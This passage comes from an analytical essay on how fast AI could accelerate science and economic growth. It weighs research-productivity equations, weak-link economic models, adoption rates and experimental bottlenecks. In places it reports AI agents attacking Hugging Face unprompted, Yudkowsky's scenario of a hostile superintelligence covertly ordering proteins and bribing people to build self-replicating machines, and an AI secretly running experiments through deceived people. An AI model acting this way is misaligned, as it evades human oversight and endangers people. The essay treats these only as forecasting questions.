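*S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology as measured by productivity, and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 accounts for duplicated work, so a hundredfold increase in researchers makes progress only about 32 times as fast. The exponent −2.4 accounts for easy ideas running out. Each time technology doubles, the same researchers advance it at less than a fifth of their previous rate. Both values come from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who assumed the first and estimated the second from data for 1930 to 2015.

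When research effort grows 4% a year, the equation has technology growing at a steady 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4% / 2.4). A hundred years at that rate makes technology about 3.5 times as productive, which is what MacAskill and Moorhouse mean by a century of progress.

To fit a century of progress into ten years, technology has to grow at 12.5% a year. Research effort must first jump 21.5-fold, since 21.5^0.75 = 10. It must then grow by 40% a year to compensate for easy ideas running out, reaching about 620 times its original level by the end of the decade (21.5 × 1.4^10). If effort instead grows smoothly from parity, it has to roughly double every year, a thousandfold increase over the decade. The table gives the equation's solutions for several patterns of growth.

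| Research effort over ten years | Years of progress at today's rate |
|---|---|
| Grows 4% a year, as now | 10 |
| Jumps tenfold, then grows 4% a year | 36 |
| Jumps a hundredfold, then grows 4% a year | 83 |
| Jumps 21.5-fold, then grows 40% a year | 100 |
| Grows fivefold every year (the conservative case) | About 300 |

A single tenfold increase in research effort is therefore far too little to produce a century of progress. But in the conservative case, there is ten thousand times more research effort than that progress requires, which is far more than enough even with steep diminishing returns.

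The weakness is that MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the equation far outside the range of past data. The effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold over the nine decades to 2020, and they apply the same exponents to a ten million-fold rise. The exponents could also be too pessimistic for AI. The economists Ekerdt and Wu argue that about half of the apparent duplication happens because the ablest people become researchers first, so each new recruit is less able on average. Copies of an AI would not become less able as their number grew.

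### What more intelligence cannot speed up

Amodei begins with the obstacles this equation leaves out. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, each running 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks how much it could get done.

To answer, he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, training more pilots gains it nothing. The marginal return to intelligence is how much a task benefits from a little more intelligence, and it falls when the task is short of something else. Amodei lists five things that could run short or get in the way:

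- **The speed of the physical world.** Cells take days to grow, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, tiny errors of measurement grow until even a vastly better mind can predict only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and governments hold back technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
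- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

He thinks these still leave biology a lot of room. By his estimate, about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the field's progress. Most are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. He believes AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, because they seem to depend on skill. The same few people tend to make them, often on small budgets and years later than they could have. Most of the discoveries are also independent, so AI could pursue many at once. He concludes that AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. That might include preventing nearly all infectious disease, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan to about 150.

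Amodei has worked as a biologist, and he presents this as a guess. His best example, CRISPR, supports him less than it seems to. He says scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool. But the biologists who noticed the strange repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987 didn't know what they were for, and it took until 2007 for an experiment to show that bacteria use them to fight viruses. A cleverer scientist might have guessed this sooner, but someone would still have had to do the experiments.

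### Slower than months, faster than decades

Amodei rejects the idea that superintelligence would transform the world almost at once, because people or machines would still have to build hardware and run experiments. He is open to 1,000 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. That would require almost everything to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of new laboratory equipment. In a footnote, he says AI will probably build better AI, but with less effect than people imagine, because the extra intelligence would face the same limits.

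A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that Amodei pictures top human scientists running 100 times faster and gives no reason why AI would stop at their level. This is a fair complaint about his premise. Amodei would reply that even a smarter mind has to wait for cells to grow, which is true. He and Yudkowsky disagree about how many rounds of waiting a superintelligence would need. Amodei says "a few tries" and Yudkowsky says almost none, but Amodei has no more evidence for his estimate than Yudkowsky has for his.

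Amodei disagrees with people who expect decades, arguing that most of the limits would loosen. AI might develop cell tests that replace animal experiments, build better instruments, or help reform the clinical trial system. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that once experiments become the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the best ones and analysing the results. Companies would have strong reasons to move workers into running experiments under AI direction, and later to build robots for the job.

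Some obstacles are hardly technical. Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence* gives the examples of American healthcare and defence procurement. People have proposed creative reforms of both for decades, but the political will to adopt them is missing.

Clinical trials are a good test of how far such limits can loosen, because they involve both biology and bureaucracy. Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months, and a trial needs a huge number of patients to detect such a small benefit. That number falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks about a year per drug would be fast enough for his forecast.

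*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, from Asimov Press, replies that a better drug doesn't remove the practical delays. Someone still has to recruit 1,000 patients at ten sites, work out what unclear regulations require, and ship temperature-sensitive vials across several states. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) says that AI may make promising molecules much easier to find but does little to speed up proving that they are safe and effective. It expects drug companies to press for shorter trials, or in some cases for skipping traditional trials of effectiveness.

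Amodei is right that a strong effect would show up sooner and in fewer patients. But the COVID vaccines also had enormous funding, regulators who treated them as urgent, and a disease spreading so fast that the trials soon recorded enough infections to show whether the vaccines worked. A drug taken now to prevent dementia in 20 years has none of these advantages. Amodei admits that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years and be unable to tell that they had done it. So AI could well discover a century's worth of medicines in a decade, but doctors would be using only some of them by the end of it.

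### What Amodei has changed since 2024

His estimate for medicine has barely changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he still says that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. In 2024 he counted those years from the arrival of his country of geniuses, and now he seems to count them from the present. He probably thinks the country of geniuses has nearly arrived. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that another year or two of existing trends would probably produce the country of geniuses.

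He now gives more weight to self-improvement, which he dealt with in a footnote in 2024. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He was also alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He still opposes a pause, but he now wants companies to improve their models more slowly, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

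This is a shift in emphasis. Early in 2026 the mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacked the January essay for insisting that companies must keep pushing AI capabilities forward. Anthropic has not obviously slowed down. In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's findings about the company with its chief executive's appeals. According to Cotra, Anthropic said in a regulatory filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, though she thinks it had already met it.

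Amodei can believe without contradiction that AI will improve explosively and that medicine will take 5 to 10 years, because cures depend on slow experiments. An AI needs no laboratory to break into computers, so his view implies that some of the dangers would arrive well before most of the benefits.

### Adding laboratories to the equation

MacAskill and Moorhouse know that their first equation treats all research as thought. In a second version they split research effort into cognitive work *C* and physical inputs *P*, such as equipment and manual labour, and replace *S* with

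C^0.7 × P^0.3.

They chose 0.7 because about 70% of American research spending goes on labour. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, the first jump in cognitive effort has to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and the growth after it 57% a year instead of 40%. Together these require roughly a 7,000-fold increase over the decade. In their conservative case cognitive effort grows ten-million-fold, which in this version yields about 170 years of progress, so the estimate of a century of progress in a decade still seems to hold.

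But under the second equation, more thinking can make up for almost any shortage of equipment. A field that lost 99.9% of its laboratories would return to full speed if it multiplied its thinking about 19-fold. That may be roughly right for parts of computer science, but is absurd for drug trials.

In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a harsher version, which they credit to Trammell. AI researchers would first take on the work that many can do in parallel. The remaining work would increasingly be experiments that must be done in sequence, so every tenfold increase in effort would add the same amount to the speed of progress. A ten million-fold increase would then make progress only 13 times as fast, even if researchers never ran short of easy ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that on these assumptions "the case no longer seems clear". The case is weaker still over the whole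 decade, because progress reaches that speed only at the end. If effort grows fivefold each year, the average speed is about seven times today's, which gives about 70 years of progress in ten, and fewer once easy ideas run out.

We can't tell from history which version is right, because nobody has ever multiplied the thinking in a field a million-fold while keeping its laboratories the same. The nearest case is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it did in one year what would have taken experimenters 80. Here computation replaced experiments, but AlphaFold learned from structures that experimenters had spent decades working out, and few fields have such a large and tidy stock of past results. Its predictions also leave out some of what a drug designer needs to know about a protein.

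MacAskill and Moorhouse also point out that overall progress is an average, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could add up to a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still. The arithmetic is correct, but a century of mostly theorems and software would contain no Moon landing and no atomic bomb, so it would be very different from the one in their thought experiment. The average would also tend to understate progress in the fastest fields, for the reason Trammell gives about GDP.

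A century in a decade is therefore a reasonable estimate for fields where computation can replace most experiments, and an optimistic one for medicine. Even Trammell's version implies progress several times faster than today's, but all three equations assume that more thinking always brings at least a little more progress. If some essential step cannot go any faster, progress stops accelerating once that step becomes the bottleneck, however many AI researchers there are.

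## The case for decades: unautomated tasks and slow adoption

Many economists expect steps like these to hold back the whole economy. They call such a step a weak link, meaning a task that production requires and that stays slow or scarce while machines take over other tasks. On this view, AI could soon outdo people at most cognitive work and the economy would still take decades to change, because the tasks machines could not yet do would limit production.

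The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give the most detailed version of this argument in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They built a model of the US economy, fitted it to 70 years of data and used it to simulate the future. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar timetable in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), but they start from how slowly people and organisations adopt inventions that already work.

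History seems to support the case for decades. Average income in the US has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts how electric light, engines, antibiotics and the internet all arrived without changing that rate. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, adds that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. So a technology can improve enormously without raising growth. Growth might have slowed without these inventions, in which case AI might only keep it at 2% for a while longer. But none of them could do every task a person can, as AI eventually might.

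### Why free software would add only about 2%

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks go together in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At σ = 1 or above, an unlimited supply of any one task would make output unlimited. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for research with laboratories has σ = 1, so in their model enough thinking can replace almost all the equipment. Jones and Tonetti assume that σ is well below 1, so that every task is essential.

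When σ = 1/2, output behaves like the average speed of a journey. If a leg that takes up 2% of the travel time becomes instantaneous, the journey takes 98% as long, so the average speed rises by about 2%. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so unlimited free software would likewise raise output by about 2%.

For other values of σ, output *Y* depends on the amounts of the separate tasks, *Y₁*, *Y₂* and so on, through

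Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

where the *a*'s are fixed weights. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so the term for a task in unlimited supply shrinks to zero. Each term's share of the total equals that task's share of spending. If tasks with a combined share *s* become unlimited, the right-hand side falls to 1 − *s* of its old value, and output is multiplied by

(1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

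With σ = 1/2 this is 1/(1 − *s*), as in the journey.

| Tasks in unlimited supply | Share of spending | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Cognitive work (half of all pay) | 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| All but one-twentieth of the economy | 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Free software adds little to total output at any of these values. The bottom row is far less certain, with gains ranging from less than fourfold to 8,000-fold depending on a number nobody has measured in an economy like that.

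Jones and Tonetti set σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, at 0.5 in January 2026 and at 0.3 by March. Estimates of how easily equipment replaces workers are around 0.4 to 0.5, but they argue that the figure for tasks should be lower because firms also respond to high wages by automating more tasks. They also point to computers, which are everywhere yet account for only a few per cent of US output because their prices have fallen so fast.

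This is good evidence that σ has been below 1. Over decades, though, firms can find ways around a slow task. A builder short of electricians, for example, can order rooms already wired at a factory. Long-run σ could therefore be higher than the historical data suggest.

### What machines have taken over since 1950

To turn this formula into a forecast, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how fast machines take over tasks. No statistical agency records that, so they asked ChatGPT. For each industry, it listed about 150 essential tasks that people could in principle do, then estimated how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. This means they took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. At that pace, the human share would take about 80 more years to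 fall from 19% to 5%.

A firm hands a task to a machine once the machine costs no more than a person, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving and people mostly don't. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. They also estimate that if firms had stopped handing over new tasks in 1950, while the existing kinds of machine went on improving, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared.

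The paper calls its use of ChatGPT a "heroic measurement", and the caution is justified. Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate cuts the machines' lead over people from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, so the paper's account of the past depends heavily on whether ChatGPT correctly dated the automation of tasks such as factory management.

### Simulating the future

Jones and Tonetti's model of the future adds research. Machines take over tasks in producing new ideas as well as goods, the ideas make machines better, and better machines take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti run this model at two speeds.

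In the slow scenario, AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years. The January 2026 draft by Jones and Tonetti projected output per person only 4% above its old trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060. The March draft lowered the 2060 figure to 13% and projected growth of just 2.5% a year by 2075.

In the fast version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Infinite income means the equations no longer describe anything real, but growth would be extremely fast well before then. According to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), on the blog Bayesian Investor, growth in this version reaches 13% by 2040 in a later draft. In the March draft, the fast version starts with growth of 4.2% a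 year, about twice the actual rate, so it isn't a forecast from the present economy.

Jones and Tonetti run each version with three possible endings: machines eventually do every task, people keep about 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. In the slow version, the three paths look almost identical for about 75 years. Only then does growth explode in the first case and sink towards 0.5% a year in the second. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put infinite income in the third case 178 years away. Readers often come away with the idea that weak links delay explosive growth by 75 years, which is the wording in Balsinde's *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar the two gave that February. In the paper, 75 years is roughly how long it takes for the three paths to diverge.

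By March that explosion had gone. The model has a threshold much like Davidson's *r* = 1, which Jones and Tonetti calculate approximately as

Φ ≈ (people's own rate of improvement + x/(1−σ)) / growth rate of output.

Here *x* is the share of remaining tasks that machines take over each year. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes, even if people always do some of the work, in a share that shrinks towards zero. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate. With people improving by 0.5% a year, *x* at 1.7% and output growing by 3%, σ = 0.5 gives a Φ of 1.3, and σ = 0.3 gives just under 1. In the full model, Φ fell from 1.40 in January to 0.95 in March. At 0.95, growth would rise slowly towards 19% a year, at which output doubles in under four years.

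So the model is a poor guide to the distant future, where a modest change in σ determines whether growth explodes. The slow version's forecast for 2060 hardly changed between drafts. The model's forecasts for the next few decades depend on how fast machines improve and take over tasks, and they range from an economy 13% richer than its trend in 2060 to one that has already exploded by then. Jones and Tonetti, who published another draft in November 2026, regard the two versions as extremes, with the truth somewhere between them.

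Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, according to his slides for a talk in May. In the published version of his essay, he writes that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes almost all the weak links. He has been a paid employee of Anthropic, on leave from Stanford, since 30 June 2026, though the company approached him only after he had finished the essay.

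### What double-digit growth would require

Other economists accept that AI is progressing fast but still expect moderate growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they consider annual growth of 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than 10% or more. Growth of 4.7% a year would still make people twice as rich in 15 years.

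On this view, double-digit growth needs several conditions to hold at once. Automation has to spread quickly through the whole economy, firms have to invest, and people have to be both willing and able to keep buying what machines make. AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the gain, and automated research has to make technology improve explosively.

The condition about spending applies the weak-link argument to consumers. As machine-made goods get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on things that are still scarce, such as personal care or a house in a good location. This shift holds down measured growth, as Trammell describes.

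Listing the conditions separately can make fast growth look less likely than it is, because the conditions tend to come true together. AI that could automate most research would probably help automate many other jobs too. Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US income per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 14%, so the bet is a weak test of their baseline.

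### AI as a normal technology

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms use a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption alone can take decades. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet were. Such technologies can transform a society, but people have to find uses for them first.

Their essay separates three stages. Researchers invent a method, such as a new kind of language model. Companies turn it into applications that work reliably for a particular purpose. People and organisations adopt those applications and change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden advance in methods may take a long time to change how people work.

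People who expect slow adoption use electric power as their main historical example. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Many owners replaced a large steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the rest of the building as it was. The big savings came when firms redesigned their factories around production lines, reorganised the work and trained people differently. Even with better motors, they would still have had to learn how to do this by trial and error.

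Safety checks add further delay where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical-records company Epic that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly detected what doctors already knew. Hospitals have good reason to spend years checking such a system, and regulators have good reason to require it. Driverless cars have taken a long time for similar reasons. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since the US military's research agency held a race for them in 2005.

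AI has improved very quickly since the essay appeared. This weakens the hope that slow invention would give us more time, but not the argument about the later stages. More capable AI could shorten those stages, though. A firm that bought electric motors had to work out how to use them, whereas an AI agent could help to redesign the factory. If the agent could also read the manuals, attend meetings and learn the job like a new employee, the firm would need to reorganise much less before getting some benefit. The firm would still need to decide whom to hold responsible for the agent's mistakes.

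### How much firms use AI now

Adoption in late 2026 is wide but mostly shallow. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

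Companies can also use AI without gaining from it. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and that share had not grown. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, US Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that adoption was growing rapidly, but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. They judged its effect on national productivity small so far, and thought the recent productivity improvement probably had causes that predated the spread of generative AI. Most of their analysis dates from June.

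These figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account well. AI can already do far more than most firms use it for. But the surveys mostly describe tools that help a person with a job, and they may be a poor guide to how quickly firms would adopt AI that could do the whole job. They also count a small accountancy practice and a leading AI company equally. Slow adoption by the average firm does not slow the automation of AI research, which needs only a handful of companies.

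Competition should speed up adoption elsewhere. If one insurer can settle claims at a tenth of the cost, its rivals have to follow or lose customers. New firms can also organise themselves around AI from the start, so adoption doesn't have to wait for older companies to change their habits. This is a strong reason to expect fast adoption in software, advertising, finance and other businesses where customers can easily switch.

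Competition is a weaker reason to expect fast adoption in other sectors. Courts, schools and public hospitals don't usually go bankrupt because a rival is more efficient, and airlines don't fall behind their rivals by obeying a safety rule that binds them all. Factory owners also competed with one another when they were adopting electricity, and the change still took about 40 years. Moving too fast can even hurt a company's competitive position. The driverless-taxi company Cruise lost its permits in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. Rivalry between countries might push governments to loosen safety rules, but nobody knows how far they would go.

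### Moving workers to the last task

Damon Binder, who has estimated how fast an automated economy could grow, disputes the idea that a few remaining human tasks would hold down output. He argues that if AI does nineteen tasks out of twenty, the workers it frees can do the twentieth.

The formula for unlimited tasks leaves out the gain from people moving to the tasks that remain. Jones and Tonetti calculate the gain "assuming no other changes", so the people who used to do the automated tasks in effect stop working. Suppose instead that people do twenty equally costly tasks, AI takes over nineteen, and everyone moves to the last one. Twenty times as many people now do it. If they are all equally good at it, output rises twentyfold even at σ = 0, where the original formula gives no gain. At σ = 0.3, the gain is about 72-fold (20 × 3.6) instead of 3.6-fold.

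The correction also raises the estimates in the smaller examples. With σ = 1/2, free software would add about 4% to output instead of 2% if the workers and equipment now used to produce software moved elsewhere and were just as useful there. On the same assumption, the gain from unlimited cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would rise from 19% to about 78%.

Binder is right about these one-off calculations, but his point doesn't overturn the simulations, which already include it. Jones and Tonetti list the concentration of labour on fewer tasks as one of the ways automation raises output. Growth in their simulations is still slow because machines take so long to take over the tasks. If it took 60 years to automate the nineteen tasks, even a twentyfold gain would amount to only about 5% a year.

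Binder also has to assume that the freed workers can do the remaining tasks. Retraining enough accountants as electricians would take years. Extra people would help little with a drug trial that has to follow its patients for five years, and hardly at all if the scarce input is land or copper. His reply is therefore strongest when the last tasks are ordinary work that many people could learn, and weakest when they involve waiting or a resource that AI cannot supply.

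### How soon machines could do everything

The Bayesian Investor blog accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's framework but disputes the dates. It predicts robots that can do general work as well as a typical person by around 2030, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. Once people no longer do any essential tasks, the slow improvement of human labour stops limiting output.

Jones and Tonetti's equations support the claim that the dates of automation matter this much, since weak links slow growth severely only if they last. In their main case, where equipment's share of income stays steady, automating a share *x* of the remaining tasks each year adds about *x*/(1−σ) to growth in output per worker. At σ = 0.3 and the historical automation rate of 1.7% a year, that is 2.4 percentage points. At ten times that rate, it would be 24 points if equipment kept pace.

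The data are not enough to establish how long these bottlenecks will last. Bayesian Investor points out that the data series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI agents could do much. A trend across tractors, typewriters and spreadsheets may also be a bad guide to systems that learn many kinds of task at once, because each earlier machine took over a narrow set of jobs and engineers had to start from scratch for the next set.

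Still, the evidence for robots by 2030 is thin. METR has tracked rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, and Bayesian Investor argues that physical work will follow the same pattern. It regards the remaining problems with robots as fairly ordinary hardware engineering. That may be so, but ordinary engineering can take a long time when a machine has to be cheap, durable and safe around people. Success at writing code is also weak evidence that AI will soon be able to calm a patient with dementia at night or rewire an old building, two of Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people seem likely to do for decades.

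Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes a different complaint, that the model contains nothing specific to AI. All new ideas go into one pool, which raises productivity across all tasks. The model therefore can't represent AI that improves itself faster than other technology improves, or digital workers that a company can copy as it buys more chips. It also doesn't let inventors target bottlenecks. If a shortage of electricians held back the economy, their wages would soar, and whoever built a robot electrician would make a fortune.

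That incentive is real, but the model captures only part of it. In the model, higher wages make firms switch to machines sooner but don't draw research towards the scarce task. Even so, a large reward can't guarantee an invention. Companies have had a strong incentive to replace drivers for 20 years and have made slow progress. Coey offers no alternative forecast and concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

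Some human tasks may last for generations without stopping a takeoff. Parents may always want a person to run the kindergarten, and fans may always want people to play football. Bayesian Investor argues that heavy industry can expand without this kind of work. Such tasks could keep measured GDP growth low while mines, chip plants and robot factories multiplied. The weak links that matter for these industries are in their own supply chains, such as repairing equipment, connecting power and, for new designs, running the experiments.

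## Can invention run ahead of experiments?

Engineers rarely get a new kind of machine right the first time. They build it, see how it fails and try again. The main difference between the months view and the years view is how many such rounds a superintelligence would need. If each round took three months, two rounds would take six months and thirty would take seven and a half years, however quickly the AI thought between rounds.

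### Designing a machine nobody has built

The standard example is molecular nanotechnology, meaning machines about the size of large molecules that build things by placing other molecules one at a time. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s. In the early 2000s the chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines could not work, partly because atoms would stick to the tools that handled them. Drexler disagreed, and nobody has yet built such a machine.

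In 2022 Yudkowsky used nanotechnology to illustrate how a hostile superintelligence might win. *Contra EY*, a reply on the forum LessWrong that year, quotes the passage. In his scenario, the AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then bribes or persuades someone to mix the results. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds tougher machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air. Yudkowsky called this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do. In a similar forecast quoted by Epoch AI, Cotra wrote that a year or two after getting to work, a vast population of superhuman AIs would probably develop technology such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at nearly the speed of light.

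The case for designing such things with few experiments starts from how much people already know. One commenter on the LessWrong post points out that an AI in 1760 would have needed many experiments to learn what matter is made of, whereas an AI today can start from modern physics. Existing data may also contain answers that no human has pieced together. The AI can also choose what to build, so if some proteins fold in ways that are hard to predict, it can avoid them and use a larger number of simple, predictable parts. This last argument is a good one, because an engineer only has to understand the parts in the design, not whatever evolution produced, as a biologist does.

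Knowing the laws of physics doesn't make the equations easy to solve, though. An exact description of *n* quantum particles, each with two possible states, takes 2^*n* numbers. For 50 particles that is about 10^15, and for 300 it is about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists use approximations instead, and they learn where an approximation fails by comparing it with experiments. *Contra EY* doubts that any AI could simulate the physical world both accurately and efficiently. The commenter replies that an AI might find better shortcuts for the few kinds of molecule it cares about. It probably would, but nobody could check those shortcuts against measurements of a truly new kind of machine until someone built one.

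### What the history of invention suggests

*Contra EY* begins with some of the fastest engineering projects on record. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days. Moderna made the first batch of its COVID vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. But these teams built on decades of earlier work, and new kinds of technology have taken much longer. The Wright brothers spent four years on their first successful aeroplane, and mass production took another 23. Submarines took 63 years to get from a working prototype to sinking a warship. *Contra EY* concludes that an AI would need at least 30 years before it could manage without human labour.

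That estimate is too confident, because it is based on calendar years rather than years of work. As the same commenter notes, for much of that time few people were trying to build submarines, and inventors often had to wait for better materials. The starting date also matters. The post starts the atomic bomb's timeline with Einstein's theory of relativity, 40 years before Hiroshima, but the bomb took less than seven years from the discovery of fission in December 1938.

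mRNA vaccines appear on both of the post's lists, at 45 days on one and 36 years on the other. Researchers spent most of those 36 years learning how to keep the mRNA intact and get it into cells. After that, designing a vaccine against a new virus mostly meant changing the sequence. So how fast an AI could invent nanotechnology depends on how much groundwork people have already done. They have done a lot for machines made of protein, and companies already make proteins to order, but they have done very little for the hard, diamond-like machines in Yudkowsky's final step.

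Even a perfect designer would face some of the delay. The post quotes another forum user, who says that a new chip takes about 14 to 24 weeks to make in a factory already equipped for it. A designer who waits for each result therefore gets two to four attempts a year. An AI could shorten the wait, but only after someone had designed and installed faster machines.

Secrecy would also slow an AI down. One reader accepts that an AI would need lots of trial and error, but expects it to work much faster than people do, provided that humans cooperate. An AI in hiding would have to run its experiments through people it had fooled, a few at a time. If a company had openly asked it for better materials, it could use whole laboratories. It is therefore more plausible that an AI would develop nanotechnology with people's cooperation than as a secret first move.

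Another commenter promised to explain in detail how an AI could defeat humanity within about a year without any such explosion in its abilities. They said the draft was 45% finished, but a later reader noticed that their account had apparently been deactivated.

### Estimating how hard a technology is

Hardly anyone has worked out how hard nanotechnology would be to build. Epoch AI complains about this kind of gap. The only public example it can think of that combines an engineering design with explicit assumptions about AI is Damon Binder's study of how fast robots could expand solar power.

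Its three-step method starts with a concrete definition, such as a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them onwards. Analysts would then make assumptions about the AI, for example that it can replace any remote worker and runs on one H100, a widely used AI chip. They would estimate the time or resources needed, and vary the assumptions to see which ones change the answer.

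To address the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent, Epoch AI suggests starting with a case that is easier to picture: a billion AIs that each match the top human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. If they couldn't, a superintelligence still might, but people could then argue about which extra ability would make the difference.

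Epoch AI's rocket example shows how much theory can settle in advance. Tsiolkovsky's equation is

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(mass with fuel / mass without fuel).

Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. Burning hydrogen with oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres per second, so a single-stage rocket has to weigh about 8.5 times as much full as empty (e^(9.4/4.4)). With gunpowder, whose exhaust speed is roughly 1 kilometre per second, the ratio would be about 12,000. Tsiolkovsky could therefore rule out gunpowder by calculation, but he could not calculate how to keep an engine from melting or exploding. German engineers went through years of engine tests and failed launches before one of their rockets reached space in 1944.

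Epoch AI's other main example is Arthur C. Clarke, who was about 19 years ahead of the engineers when he proposed relaying radio and telephone signals through three satellites fixed above the equator. He was right about the orbits, but he imagined space stations with crews. Neither man could tell from his calculations how many prototypes would fail. Epoch AI chose both cases to support its point, and it warns that the record might look much less impressive if we could see all the failed attempts.

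### The method applied to a home battery

Suppose the goal is a home battery that contains no lithium, cobalt or nickel and keeps 80% of its capacity after 20 years of daily use, or 7,300 charges. All the numbers here are assumptions, chosen to make the arithmetic easy:

- **The AI:** thousands of copies, each as good as the best battery scientists, that can do two months of human analysis in about a day.
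- **The laboratory:** an existing one with human technicians, which can test hundreds of cells at once and has no need for secrecy.
- **The human pace:** ten rounds of development, each with two months of analysis, one month to make the cells and six months to test them.
- **The final check:** one test of the battery's full life. At two hours for each charge and discharge, 7,300 cycles take 20 months.

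| Who develops the battery | Rounds | Length of each round | Final check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human team | 10 | 9 months | 20 months | 110 months |
| AI that only thinks faster | 10 | 7 months | 20 months | 90 months |
| AI that also learns more from each round | 3 | 7 months | 20 months | 41 months |
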